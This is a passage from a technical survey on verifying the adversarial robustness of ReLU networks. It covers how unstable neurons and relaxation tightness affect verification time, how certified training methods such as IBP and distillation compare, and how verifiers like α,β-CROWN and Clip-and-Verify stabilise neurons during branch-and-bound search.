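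| MNIST, 1 hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 4,641 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.1 | 22 s | 196 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 750 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.4 | 99 s | 306 |
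| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s | 41 |

Two of the small convolutional networks have the same architecture and the same ε of 0.1. One has 121 unstable neurons and takes 3.5 seconds per image, and the other has 546 and takes 136 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many are not provably stable and how many labels remain. The full set of networks partly supports this. The rank correlation with time is 0.67 for unstable neurons and 0.25 for all ReLUs, where 1 would mean that the networks fall in the same order as when ranked by time.

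But there are large exceptions. The network with one hidden layer and the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1 both have about 300 unstable neurons. The first takes 312 seconds to verify and the second takes 46, and the first needs more than 500 times as many subproblems. The real difference is even larger because the verifier ran out of time on 16% of images for the first network.

The residual network has by far the most unstable neurons, yet it takes only 15 seconds per image on average. Even if the 73% of images that it misclassifies took no time, the others would average about 56 seconds, much less than for the network with 298 unstable neurons.

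Time is also an imperfect measure of how hard the search is, because it includes computing the bounds. For the small certified network at ε = 0.1, computing them took nearly all of the time. The large convolutional network at the same ε needed no splits for at least 90% of images, so most of its 46 seconds probably went into bounds too. The number of subproblems measures the search more directly, and its rank correlation with the number of unstable neurons is only 0.41. From the certified network for ε = 0.1 to the one for ε = 0.2, the number of unstable neurons fell slightly while the number of subproblems rose eightfold.

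The searches also stayed far below the theoretical limit of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases for 55 unstable neurons, visiting 87 subproblems on average and 103,481 at most. Search size varied widely between images. For the adversarially trained convolutional network, the median image needed no splits, while one in a hundred needed more than 20,000.

The certified networks may be easy to verify because their training directly rewards tight relaxations, rather than because of their unstable neuron counts. The matched pair with 121 and 546 unstable neurons therefore differs in tightness as well as stability, and the comparison doesn't show which difference reduced verification time. The published tables also don't list counts and times for each image, which would have allowed a comparison within a single network.

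### Changing the relaxation but not the count

A better test would change the tightness of the relaxation while leaving the number of unstable neurons alone. Calvin Tsay did this in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, using small networks trained to imitate mathematical functions. After training, Gurobi searched each network's whole input domain for its smallest output. Tsay compared three new penalties with the RS loss and with standard penalties on the weights:

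- The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons.
- The stable-neuron penalty is the average distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one.
- The relaxation-gap penalty fixes the input at a training point and measures how far below the network's true output the linear relaxation can go.

The width of a neuron's bounds doesn't determine whether it is stable. A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 has a width of only 0.2 but is unstable, while one with bounds of 1 and 5 has a width of 4 and is stable.

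The gap penalty requires solving a linear program for at least one training point at each step. The solver's output also shows how small changes in the weights would change the optimum, and training uses this to update the weights. Tsay treats the bounds l and u as constants in this calculation, so the penalty does not directly train neurons to be stable. Adding the bound-width penalty compensates for this, at least approximately, by training the network toward narrower bounds.

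The networks had two, three or five hidden layers of 25 neurons, as in earlier experiments by Plate and colleagues. The table shows results for five layers and the two-input Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. Each penalty has a weight of 0.0001, the smallest that Tsay tried.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Relaxation gap | Subproblems | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
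| None | 125.0 | 778 | over 2.5 million | over 1,800 s |
| RS loss | 124.5 | 741 | over 2.1 million | over 1,800 s |
| L1 | 123.3 | 89 | 1,752,605 | 1,304 s |
| Stable-neuron | 101.2 | 12.7 | 357,570 | 492 s |
| Bound-width | 99.3 | 8.5 | 486,829 | 470 s |
| Relaxation-gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592 s |
| Bound-width and relaxation-gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.5 s |

The relaxation-gap penalty left every neuron unstable but cut solving time to less than a third of what it was without a penalty. The bound-width penalty made about 26 neurons stable and reduced solving time by a similar amount. Using both penalties left about as many unstable neurons as using the bound-width penalty alone, but the solver finished 186 times as fast. Networks with nearly the same number of unstable neurons can therefore differ in difficulty by more than a factor of 100.

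On the simpler Himmelblau function, the unpenalised five-layer network again exceeded the 1,800-second limit. The gap penalty cut the solving time to 582, 33 and 7 seconds as its weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, while at least 124 of the 125 neurons stayed unstable. When the penalty also included bound width, solving took 0.6 seconds or less at every weight.

The fastest of these times came from networks that were much less accurate. Averaged over three test functions, five-layer networks trained with a penalty weight of 0.0001 had slightly lower test error than the unpenalised ones, both with the gap penalty alone and with the combination. At a weight of 0.01, the error was 33 times the baseline for the gap penalty and 43 times for the combination. The fair comparison is therefore at the 0.0001 weight, between 582 and 0.6 seconds.

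In a larger example, too, solving time did not rise with the number of unstable neurons. Tsay trained networks with five hidden layers of 50 neurons for the five-input Ackley function. With the stable-neuron penalty at its weakest setting, 108 neurons were unstable and solving took 25.6 seconds. With the gap penalty, all 250 were unstable and solving took 20.5 seconds.

A network with a gap of 0.02 still needed 600,000 subproblems. Tsay attributes this to the large number of 0-or-1 variables that the solver still has to branch on. The penalty also works at individual training points with the input held fixed, and Tsay notes that this doesn't guarantee a tight relaxation when the input can vary over the whole domain. The reported gap therefore probably understates how loose the solver's relaxation is.

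The bound-width, stable-neuron and RS penalties also made training take roughly 1.4 to 3 times as long, and the gap penalty about 5 to 11 times as long. The extra training time may be worthwhile for a network that people will optimise over many times.

### Where the RS loss and L1 penalties failed

The RS loss had little effect in these experiments. On the networks with five layers of 25 neurons, it left at least 111 of the 125 neurons unstable for every function, whatever weight the loss was given. Most searches on two-input functions ran out of time. Its best result was on a network with three layers of 50 neurons for the five-input Ackley function, where it cut the average time from 1,364 to 221 seconds.

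The weak gradient of the RS loss for very unstable neurons is probably a bigger problem here, because bounds over a whole domain are usually much wider than bounds around one image. But the weights on the RS loss may also have been too small. Even the largest changed the test error of the five-layer networks by only about 5%, which suggests that it could have been increased. Tsay also tested the RS loss alone at three fixed weights, without the tuning and the L1 penalty of the 2018 experiment.

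L1 penalties failed in a different way. On the Himmelblau function, a five-layer network had 105 unstable neurons at the weakest setting, 85 at the middle one and all 125 at the strongest, where the solver again ran out of time. On the peaks function, another standard test with several local minima, the count also fell and then rose, from 101 to 76 to 125.

A likely reason is that Tsay's L1 penalty applies to the biases as well as the weights. Shrinking the weights narrows a neuron's range, but shrinking the bias moves that range towards zero. If the inputs run from −5 to 5 and the bias is zero, a first-layer neuron is unstable unless all its weights are exactly zero. The strongest L1 penalty also made the networks poor approximations, with an average test error about 1,500 times the baseline at five layers.

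To exclude fast solves with bad answers, Tsay marked the settings in which the minimum found was at least 5% worse than with the unpenalised network. On Himmelblau, this excluded every L1 result, including the network that took only 2 seconds to solve, and all but the weakest penalty on squared weights. A weak bound-width penalty made solving much faster without harming the solution.

L1 penalties did better on the two-input Ackley function, where they shortened solve times somewhat without spoiling the answer. In a separate experiment on choosing which of 50 facilities to open, the networks predicted the distribution of future costs, and the weakest L1 penalty slightly improved predictions at every depth. Whether an L1 penalty does the kind of damage seen on Himmelblau therefore depends on the task and the strength of the penalty.

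### From optimisation to robustness

Tsay's experiments give the clearest evidence that the number of unstable neurons is only part of what makes a problem hard, but they don't test robustness proofs. When a network stands in for another function, the solver has to search the network's whole domain, where nearly every neuron can switch. In the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, the share of unstable neurons near an image ranged from 0.6% to 60%. Tsay's test functions also have only two or five inputs, compared with 784 pixels for an MNIST image.

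The goal also differs. When minimising a stand-in function, the solver must find the lowest value and prove that it is the lowest. Proving robustness requires only a positive lower bound on the margin, and a single adversarial example is enough to disprove it. A loose relaxation can be sufficient for a classifier with wide margins, as in the example with Γ = 0.3, so the same reduction in the gap could save much work on one image and none on another.

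Some evidence from robustness proofs supports the same conclusion. For example, Han and Kim's two grafted networks had almost equal numbers of unstable neurons but very different provable accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues changed the verifier instead of the network. They tightened the bounds on hidden neurons during the search, which reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some problems. Tighter bounds both prove more neurons stable and shrink the triangle relaxations of the rest, so this result doesn't show how much each effect contributed. A more direct test would repeat Tsay's comparison on image classifiers, holding the number of unstable neurons constant and reducing only the relaxation gap.

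## Stable neurons in networks trained for certified robustness

The image classifiers with the highest provable accuracy come from certified training. The original methods minimise a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss, while the most successful recent ones minimise an approximation of that loss that is not a proved bound. Most of these methods don't penalise unstable neurons directly, yet their networks usually have few of them. Stability may make the networks' robustness provable, or it may be a side effect of whatever does.

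### Stable, robust and certifiable

A network with no unstable neurons can still be easy to fool. A linear classifier, for example, has no ReLUs at all. Suppose one takes images of 784 pixels, and its margin, the correct class's score minus the other class's, is 0.5 at one image. Suppose also that each pixel's weight in the margin has size 0.01. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the margin by 0.1 × 784 × 0.01 = 0.784, to −0.284. This one-line calculation is all that verification requires here, and it shows that an adversarial example exists.

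A network can also be robust at an image around which every neuron switches. Take 100 hidden neurons, where neuron i has pre-activation x′ᵢ − xᵢ, and the margin

m = 1 − 0.01 × the sum over i of max(0, x′ᵢ − xᵢ).

Every neuron changes sign at the original image, so all 100 are unstable for any ε. But at ε = 0.1 each neuron outputs at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.9. Even interval arithmetic proves this bound, because the weights leaving the neurons are small.

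A network can be provably robust on many inputs even when most of its neurons are unstable. In the single-hidden-layer MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, about 60% of the neurons were unstable around a typical image. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had trained this network to do well on their own incomplete check, which proved about 65% of test images robust. The check also proved robustness for 372 images on which the mixed-integer verifier ran out of time.

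A verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods under the same conditions. At ε = 2/255, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was correct on 72.4% of images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image failed to prove the network robust on any of the first ten test images.

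Ten images is a small sample, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a verifier on 500 images for similar networks. The verifier proved 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images robust at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it proved 17.4% robust at 1/255. The TinyImageNet network had the strongest L1 penalty of those De Palma tested, which may partly explain the higher percentage.

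Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) point out in *When to Trust AI* that linear bound propagation introduces error only at unstable neurons, so a verifier that proves every neuron stable can immediately determine whether the network is robust.

### Why robust networks tend to have stable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that very different kinds of robust training all left many neurons provably stable. They believe neurons become stable because the network has to resist perturbations. The table shows the average state of the neurons around a test image in eight of their MNIST networks. Certified training here means minimising a bound from a linear program, except in the network with one hidden layer.

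| Network and training | ε | Stably active | Stably inactive | Unstable | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 62.8% | 36.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 70.4% | 18.2% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 21.8% | 64.4% | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| 1 hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 14.8% | 25.7% | 59.5% | 4.2% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 32.3% | 65.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
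| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 66.7% | 30.9% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 83.1% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 26.1% |

Most neurons are stable in every network except the one with a single hidden layer. A likely reason is that small weights limit how far a perturbation can move the output, which makes the network more robust, and also narrow the range of each pre-activation, which makes the range less likely to include zero.

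Tjeng and colleagues write that adversarial training alone significantly increases the number of provably stable neurons. But both adversarially trained networks in the table were also trained with an L1 penalty, which can produce stable neurons by itself. Mao and colleagues also found far fewer switching neurons after adversarial training than after standard training, but they too generally used an L1 penalty.

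In the small convolutional network with certified training at ε = 0.1, the number of neurons that the verifier couldn't prove stable jumped once ε passed 0.102. This suggests that small weights aren't the whole explanation for the neurons' stability. If they were, neurons would probably become unstable at widely scattered values of ε, and the count would rise gradually.

A jump in the number of unstable neurons just above ε = 0.1 suggests that minimising the bound itself produced the stability. For a given image, each neuron stays stable up to some threshold ε, which larger weights tend to lower. Training at 0.1 encourages thresholds above 0.1 but does little to push them higher, and larger weights can help the network tell digits apart. Many thresholds would then settle slightly above 0.1. Neurons could still be active on some images and inactive on others, as a useful classifier requires.

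The other two networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested this way showed no comparable jump. One had been trained on attacks of up to 0.15, so there was no reason to expect a jump at 0.1. In the other, the network with one hidden layer, most neurons were already unstable at 0.1. The jump is therefore informative, but it was observed in only one network.

### How interval-based training works

The simplest certified training uses interval arithmetic and is known as interval bound propagation (IBP). For each training image, it works as follows:

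1. Carry the box around the image through the network to get lower and upper bounds for every layer.
2. From the bounds on the last hidden layer, compute a lower bound mₖ on the margin over each wrong label k.
3. Put these bounds into the usual classification loss, which gives log(1 + the sum over k of exp(−mₖ)).
4. Change the weights in the direction that lowers this value.

The true margins in the box are never below mₖ, so the loss in step 3 is at least as high as the loss at the worst point in the box. With nine wrong labels, it is 7.2 if every mₖ is −5, 2.3 if every mₖ is 0, and 0.37 if every mₖ is 3. Once every mₖ is positive, the bounds prove that the network is robust at that image.

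This kind of training is hard to start because the intervals grow quickly in an untrained network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that, on average, a layer whose neurons have n inputs multiplies the interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. With a common way of choosing the initial weights, this factor is 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. As a result, nearly all neurons are unstable at first, and the loss carries little information about the image.

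Training therefore begins with ε = 0 and gradually raises it to the target. Earlier methods needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes through CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues chose smaller initial weights, which keep the average width of the bounds constant from layer to layer, and added a penalty on bounds that grow during the early phase. With these and other changes, 160 passes were enough.

### Why interval training switches neurons off

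The lower bound on a margin can be written as

mₖ = (the margin with each hidden output at its midpoint) − ½ × the sum over j of |wⱼ| × widthⱼ,

where j runs over the neurons of the last hidden layer, wⱼ is the neuron's weight in the margin and widthⱼ is the width of its output range. Training can raise the bound by narrowing these ranges.

Three neurons whose pre-activation ranges all have width 1 can have output ranges of different widths. If the pre-activation range is 0.5 to 1.5, the neuron is stably active and its output range also has width 1. If it is −0.5 to 0.5, the neuron is unstable, but its output runs only from 0 to 0.5. If it is −1.5 to −0.5, the output is always 0, so its range has width 0.

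In interval arithmetic, an unstable neuron can be less harmful than a stably active one. The interval loss rewards low pre-activations rather than stability itself, and neurons become stable mainly because lowering their pre-activations far enough makes them permanently inactive. The RS loss of Xiao and colleagues instead pushes each neuron towards whichever stable state is nearer.

Shi and colleagues observed that networks trained with interval bounds had many more inactive neurons than active ones, and that a shorter warm-up made the imbalance worse. A neuron that is inactive around every training image contributes nothing to the classifier and receives no gradient from the classification loss, so it may never become active again.

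Only interval bounds seem to push neurons towards inactivity. The linear programs behind most of the certified networks in the table represent both stably active and stably inactive neurons exactly, so there is no comparable reason to turn neurons off. The small convolutional networks became more active as ε rose. At ε = 0.4, an average of at least 81% of the neurons are active for both images in a random pair, so the network applies nearly the same linear function to different images, which may be one reason for its 26% test error.

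To counter the imbalance, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation after every layer, which moves the ranges back towards zero, and a penalty during warm-up that keeps the influence of active and inactive neurons similar. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding batch normalisation to plain interval training raised standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) from 42.9% to 46.2% and certified, or provable, accuracy from 30.6% to 33.0%. Adding the penalty to the rest of their method raised standard accuracy from 46.9% to 48.3% and certified accuracy from 33.3% to 34.4%.

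Some of the inactivity was therefore unnecessary, since discouraging it produced classifiers that were better and easier to prove robust. But networks with more inactive neurons can also perform better. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that an unaltered image activates. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two newer methods turned off more neurons than plain interval training and still had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the same methods kept more neurons active. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks should keep the neurons a task needs.

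### What certified training costs

Certified training barely reduces standard accuracy on an easy task. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues' network reached 99.5% with standard training and 98.9% with interval training. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, where standard training gave 91.3% and interval training gave 67.5% at ε = 2/255 and 48.5% at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training gave 88.7% and 78.7% at the same two values of ε.

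At 8/255, though, interval training and ordinary adversarial training produced networks with about the same accuracy under attack, 35.5% and 35.9%. A better form of adversarial training reached 42.5%.

Much of the drawback comes from how tight interval bounds restrict a network. Suppose two successive layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and all the neurons between them are stably active. The true widths of the outputs are proportional to |W₂W₁|, but interval arithmetic computes |W₂||W₁|. The two agree only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In the earlier example, x + 2 and −x + 2 add up to exactly 4, but the paths from x have opposite signs, so the interval bounds are 3 and 5.

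This example also shows that stable neurons aren't enough for an interval proof. The network must also avoid cancellation, which rules out many useful ways of combining features that depend on the same pixels. Mao and colleagues describe this as a strong constraint on the weights.

Tighter bounds often make training worse. According to Mao and colleagues, Lee and co-authors attributed this to a less smooth loss, while Jovanović and co-authors attributed it to discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN's slope rule shows how a discontinuity can arise. Suppose a neuron's input z has a lower bound l near −1 and an upper bound u near 1. The line that bounds the ReLU from below has slope 1 if u is slightly larger than |l| and slope 0 if it is slightly smaller, so the line's value at z = −1 jumps from −1 to 0 as u falls below |l|. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the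 loss, whereas interval bounds change continuously.

*CTBENCH* only partly supports this account. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the output, had higher certified accuracy than plain interval training in three of five settings. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 57.1% against 56.0% at 2/255, but 32.6% against 35.3% at 8/255. Because CROWN-IBP is only partly tighter, these results are weak evidence about training with tight bounds throughout.

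De Palma cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and attempts to make these networks easier to train. If those attempts succeed, they may show that part of the accuracy loss comes from interval bounds rather than from certified training in general.

### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

The most successful recent methods rely less on the interval loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They combine it with the loss at an adversarial example, which is a lower bound.

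MTL-IBP does this with a weighted average:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (interval loss).

SABR finds an adversarial example and computes intervals only for a small box around it. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate of the loss partly offsets the attack's underestimate. De Palma calls a loss expressive if changing a parameter α can move it continuously from the pure attack loss to the pure interval loss.

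A low value of these mixed losses during training doesn't guarantee robustness, because none of them is a proved bound. A branch-and-bound verifier provides the proofs after training. Because this verifier can handle some unstable neurons, training doesn't have to remove all of them or make interval bounds tight.

The best strength of interval regularization depends strongly on ε. For CIFAR-10, De Palma set α, the weight on the interval loss in MTL-IBP, to 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. In SABR, the small box had 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 matters, because the interval loss can be enormous when the bounds are loose, but it constrains the network much less than plain interval training does.

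Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how close each network's interval bounds were to the best possible bounds. At small ε, networks with looser interval bounds consistently had higher certified accuracy. At large ε there was no clear relationship, and all the certified networks had tighter interval bounds.

They also estimated how many neurons switch near each image by checking 50 randomly perturbed copies. Certified training consistently left fewer switching neurons than adversarial training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, plain interval training left about a third as many as EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. Under attack, the interval network was 98.3% accurate and the EDAC network 99.0%. But a verifier could prove 98.3% of images robust for the interval network, and none of the first ten for the EDAC network.

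The difference for the verifier may have been even larger than this factor of three, because samples give only a lower limit on the number of unstable neurons. For the certified networks, Mao and colleagues found that the sampled counts came very close to the upper limit from interval bounds, but they don't report this comparison for the adversarially trained ones. If the bounds were loose, the verifier could have had to treat many more of the EDAC network's neurons as unstable.

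Newer methods do not always reduce certified error by much. After Mao and colleagues tuned all of them with equal care, the lowest certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 6.05%, compared with 6.20% for plain interval training.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is adversarially trained, so it is accurate but very hard to verify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which instead trains the student to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both methods add a loss term based on interval bounds to keep the student verifiable.

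The table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. All the networks except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
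| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in all three settings, while CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy. De Palma reports 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy for CC-Dist at 1/255 on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images.

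The small differences between the leading methods may not mean much. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, with a margin of error of half a point, so AD-CERT's lead of 0.32 points could be due to chance. Results also depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, it reached 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure, though they acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the gap. De Palma also tuned settings on the evaluation images, as is common in the field, which probably makes the results slightly optimistic.

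Certified accuracy has improved more at a perturbation radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, adding adversarial attacks to interval training raised certified accuracy by about nine points and standard accuracy by more than eleven. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues' best run reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, and the best ReLU result improved by less than one point over the next five years.

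SortNet does much better at ε = 8/255 without relying on stable neurons. Its design guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input, so a prediction with a wide enough margin is certified automatically. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this ε. But SortNet falls far behind the best ReLU networks at the smaller values of ε.

### Whether stability causes certifiability

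The best evidence that reducing instability makes networks easier to verify comes from IBP-R, which De Palma and co-authors introduced in 2022. It combines adversarial training with a penalty on the area of each neuron's triangle relaxation, −l·u/2. Stable neurons have no triangle, so the penalty applies only to unstable ones. The penalty does not include a bound on the margin.

Like the RS loss, the area penalty depends on the product u·l, but it keeps growing as a neuron becomes more unstable, whereas the RS loss levels off. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached a certified accuracy of 60.8% and a standard accuracy of 79.6%. Its certified accuracy was within three points of MTL-IBP's in the same experiments, and far above the 1.2% that De Palma's verifier could prove for an adversarially trained network.

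The comparison with adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because the IBP-R network also trained for 160 passes instead of 30, with a different optimiser and attacks about twice as large. IBP-R's penalty also shrinks the triangle relaxations of neurons that remain unstable, and De Palma gives no count of unstable neurons. Still, a stronger L1 penalty can't explain the gain, because IBP-R used a weaker one than the adversarially trained network. Grafting, which makes selected neurons linear, also raised provable accuracy sharply.

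There is also good evidence for the opposite direction. Interval training and the linear-program method are designed to produce a provable margin, and stable neurons appear as a by-product. The jump just past the training ε and interval training's tendency to produce inactive neurons are both consistent with this. Chen and colleagues likewise say that many certified training methods reduce the number of unstable neurons while tightening bounds, often lowering standard accuracy.

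Most plausibly, training for provable margins produces stable neurons, and these neurons make the margins easier for a verifier to prove. Small weights contribute to both stability and robustness, which makes the correlation between them look stronger than either effect alone would.

Rewarding stability directly has brought only small gains in certified networks, which suggests that a lack of stability is not their main limitation. Shi and colleagues note that Lee and co-authors found no improvement from adding the RS loss to certified training. In pruned networks, Li and colleagues' normalised version of the loss raised provable accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points, while the original RS loss made results worse.

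The accuracy of AD-CERT under attack is 68.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 36.7% at 8/255 and 31.1% on TinyImageNet, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3, 0.9 and 3.0 points, respectively, to the certified accuracies of these networks. Any larger gain would require training more robust networks, regardless of how many neurons are stable.

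## How current verifiers stabilise neurons during the search

Training can make neurons stable, and a verifier stabilises more of them as it searches, because each split restricts it to a smaller set of inputs. A neuron whose input changes sign within the full input region may keep one sign throughout the smaller set. This works on any ReLU network, and the proof applies to the original network because the verifier doesn't change any weights.

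### How one split stabilises other neurons

The worked example for the mixed-integer program had two inputs, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6, and one unstable neuron, with pre-activation x₁ − x₂. Suppose the network also has neuron A, with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, and neuron B, with pre-activation x₂ − x₁ + 0.1. The table shows the exact pre-activation ranges of A and B before and after a split on the original neuron.

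| Neuron | Full region | Original neuron inactive | Original neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| B | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

If the original neuron is inactive, only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ remain. Both inputs must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and A and B are stably active, so this half needs no more splits. In the other half, A and B remain unstable. A single split can therefore stabilise several other neurons in one half and none in the other.

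### One step of the search

α,β-CROWN starts with an attack, then tries to prove the property without splitting, as Davis, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). If neither settles the problem, it begins branch and bound. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of unsettled subproblems and compute a linear lower bound on the margin for each, adjusting the slopes of the lines below the ReLUs to make the bound as high as possible.
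2. Discard every subproblem whose bound is positive, since it is proved.
3. In each of the others, choose an unstable neuron.
4. Create one subproblem with the neuron active and one with it inactive. In each, replace the ReLU with the matching line and record the constraint on the sign of z.
5. Put the new subproblems back in the queue.

Bound propagation minimises a linear function over the whole box, so it ignores the recorded constraint unless the constraint is built into that function. In the worked example, the margin with the original neuron inactive is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, and its minimum over the box is 0.25. In this half, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the function there. The minimum of the new function over the box is therefore still a valid lower bound on the margin in this half. With β = 1 the function becomes 2x₁ − 0.35, and the bound rises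 to 0.45, which is the exact minimum. The verifier adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together, and these are the β and α in the tool's name.

These computations are all matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems at once. For problems with only a few inputs, verifiers often split the range of an input instead of splitting on a neuron. This also stabilises neurons, because a smaller input region narrows every neuron's range.

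However, Zhou and colleagues point out that existing implementations compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and then tighten only the final bound. Hidden neurons outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds after every split would take too long. In the example, such a verifier would use the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂ but still treat A and B as unstable, and might waste splits on them.

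### Detecting the new stability

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) introduced VeriStable, a verifier that looks for neurons that have become stable within a branch. It extends NeuralSAT, a verifier whose search method comes from programs for solving logic puzzles. VeriStable tightens the bounds in each branch and fixes the state of any neuron that can no longer switch. In the paper's small example, a linear program raises one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, so the verifier needs to consider only three of the four hidden neurons. This happens before any split, and the first split stabilises no more neurons, so the example mainly illustrates the benefit of better bounds.

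VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. This gain is the combined effect of stabilising neurons, searching branches in parallel, and restarting the search with what the verifier had learned so far. The paper reports that each change helped.

Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, makes frequent updates affordable by reusing the linear functions that bound propagation has already produced for each neuron. It uses the split constraints in two ways:

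- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining inputs, then recalculates every neuron's bounds over it. In the example, both inputs now run from 0.4 to 0.6. This proves A stable, but B's range over the smaller box is −0.1 to 0.3, so B still counts as unstable.
- Complete clipping minimises each neuron's linear function subject to the constraint itself. This gives B a lower bound of 0.1 and proves it stable. With one constraint, the method only has to find the best value of a single multiplier, which it does exactly by sorting. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

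The verifier can also use the linear bound on the margin as a constraint. The property already holds wherever this bound is positive, so the verifier can search only the rest of the box.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Repeating bound propagation on it can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while recalculating from the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. In another test, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. The two methods produced about equally accurate bounds.

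α,β-CROWN included Clip-and-Verify when it won the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the team's account that it cut running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The two standard methods for choosing which neuron to split are BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, using values the verifier has already computed. FSB, the usual choice in α,β-CROWN, uses these estimates to make a shortlist and then tries one split on each candidate.

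Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. They tested this in α,β-CROWN and in Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that runs on ordinary processors. In Marabou, they score a split by the number of neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while a split that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The formula therefore penalises lopsided splits like the one in the worked example.

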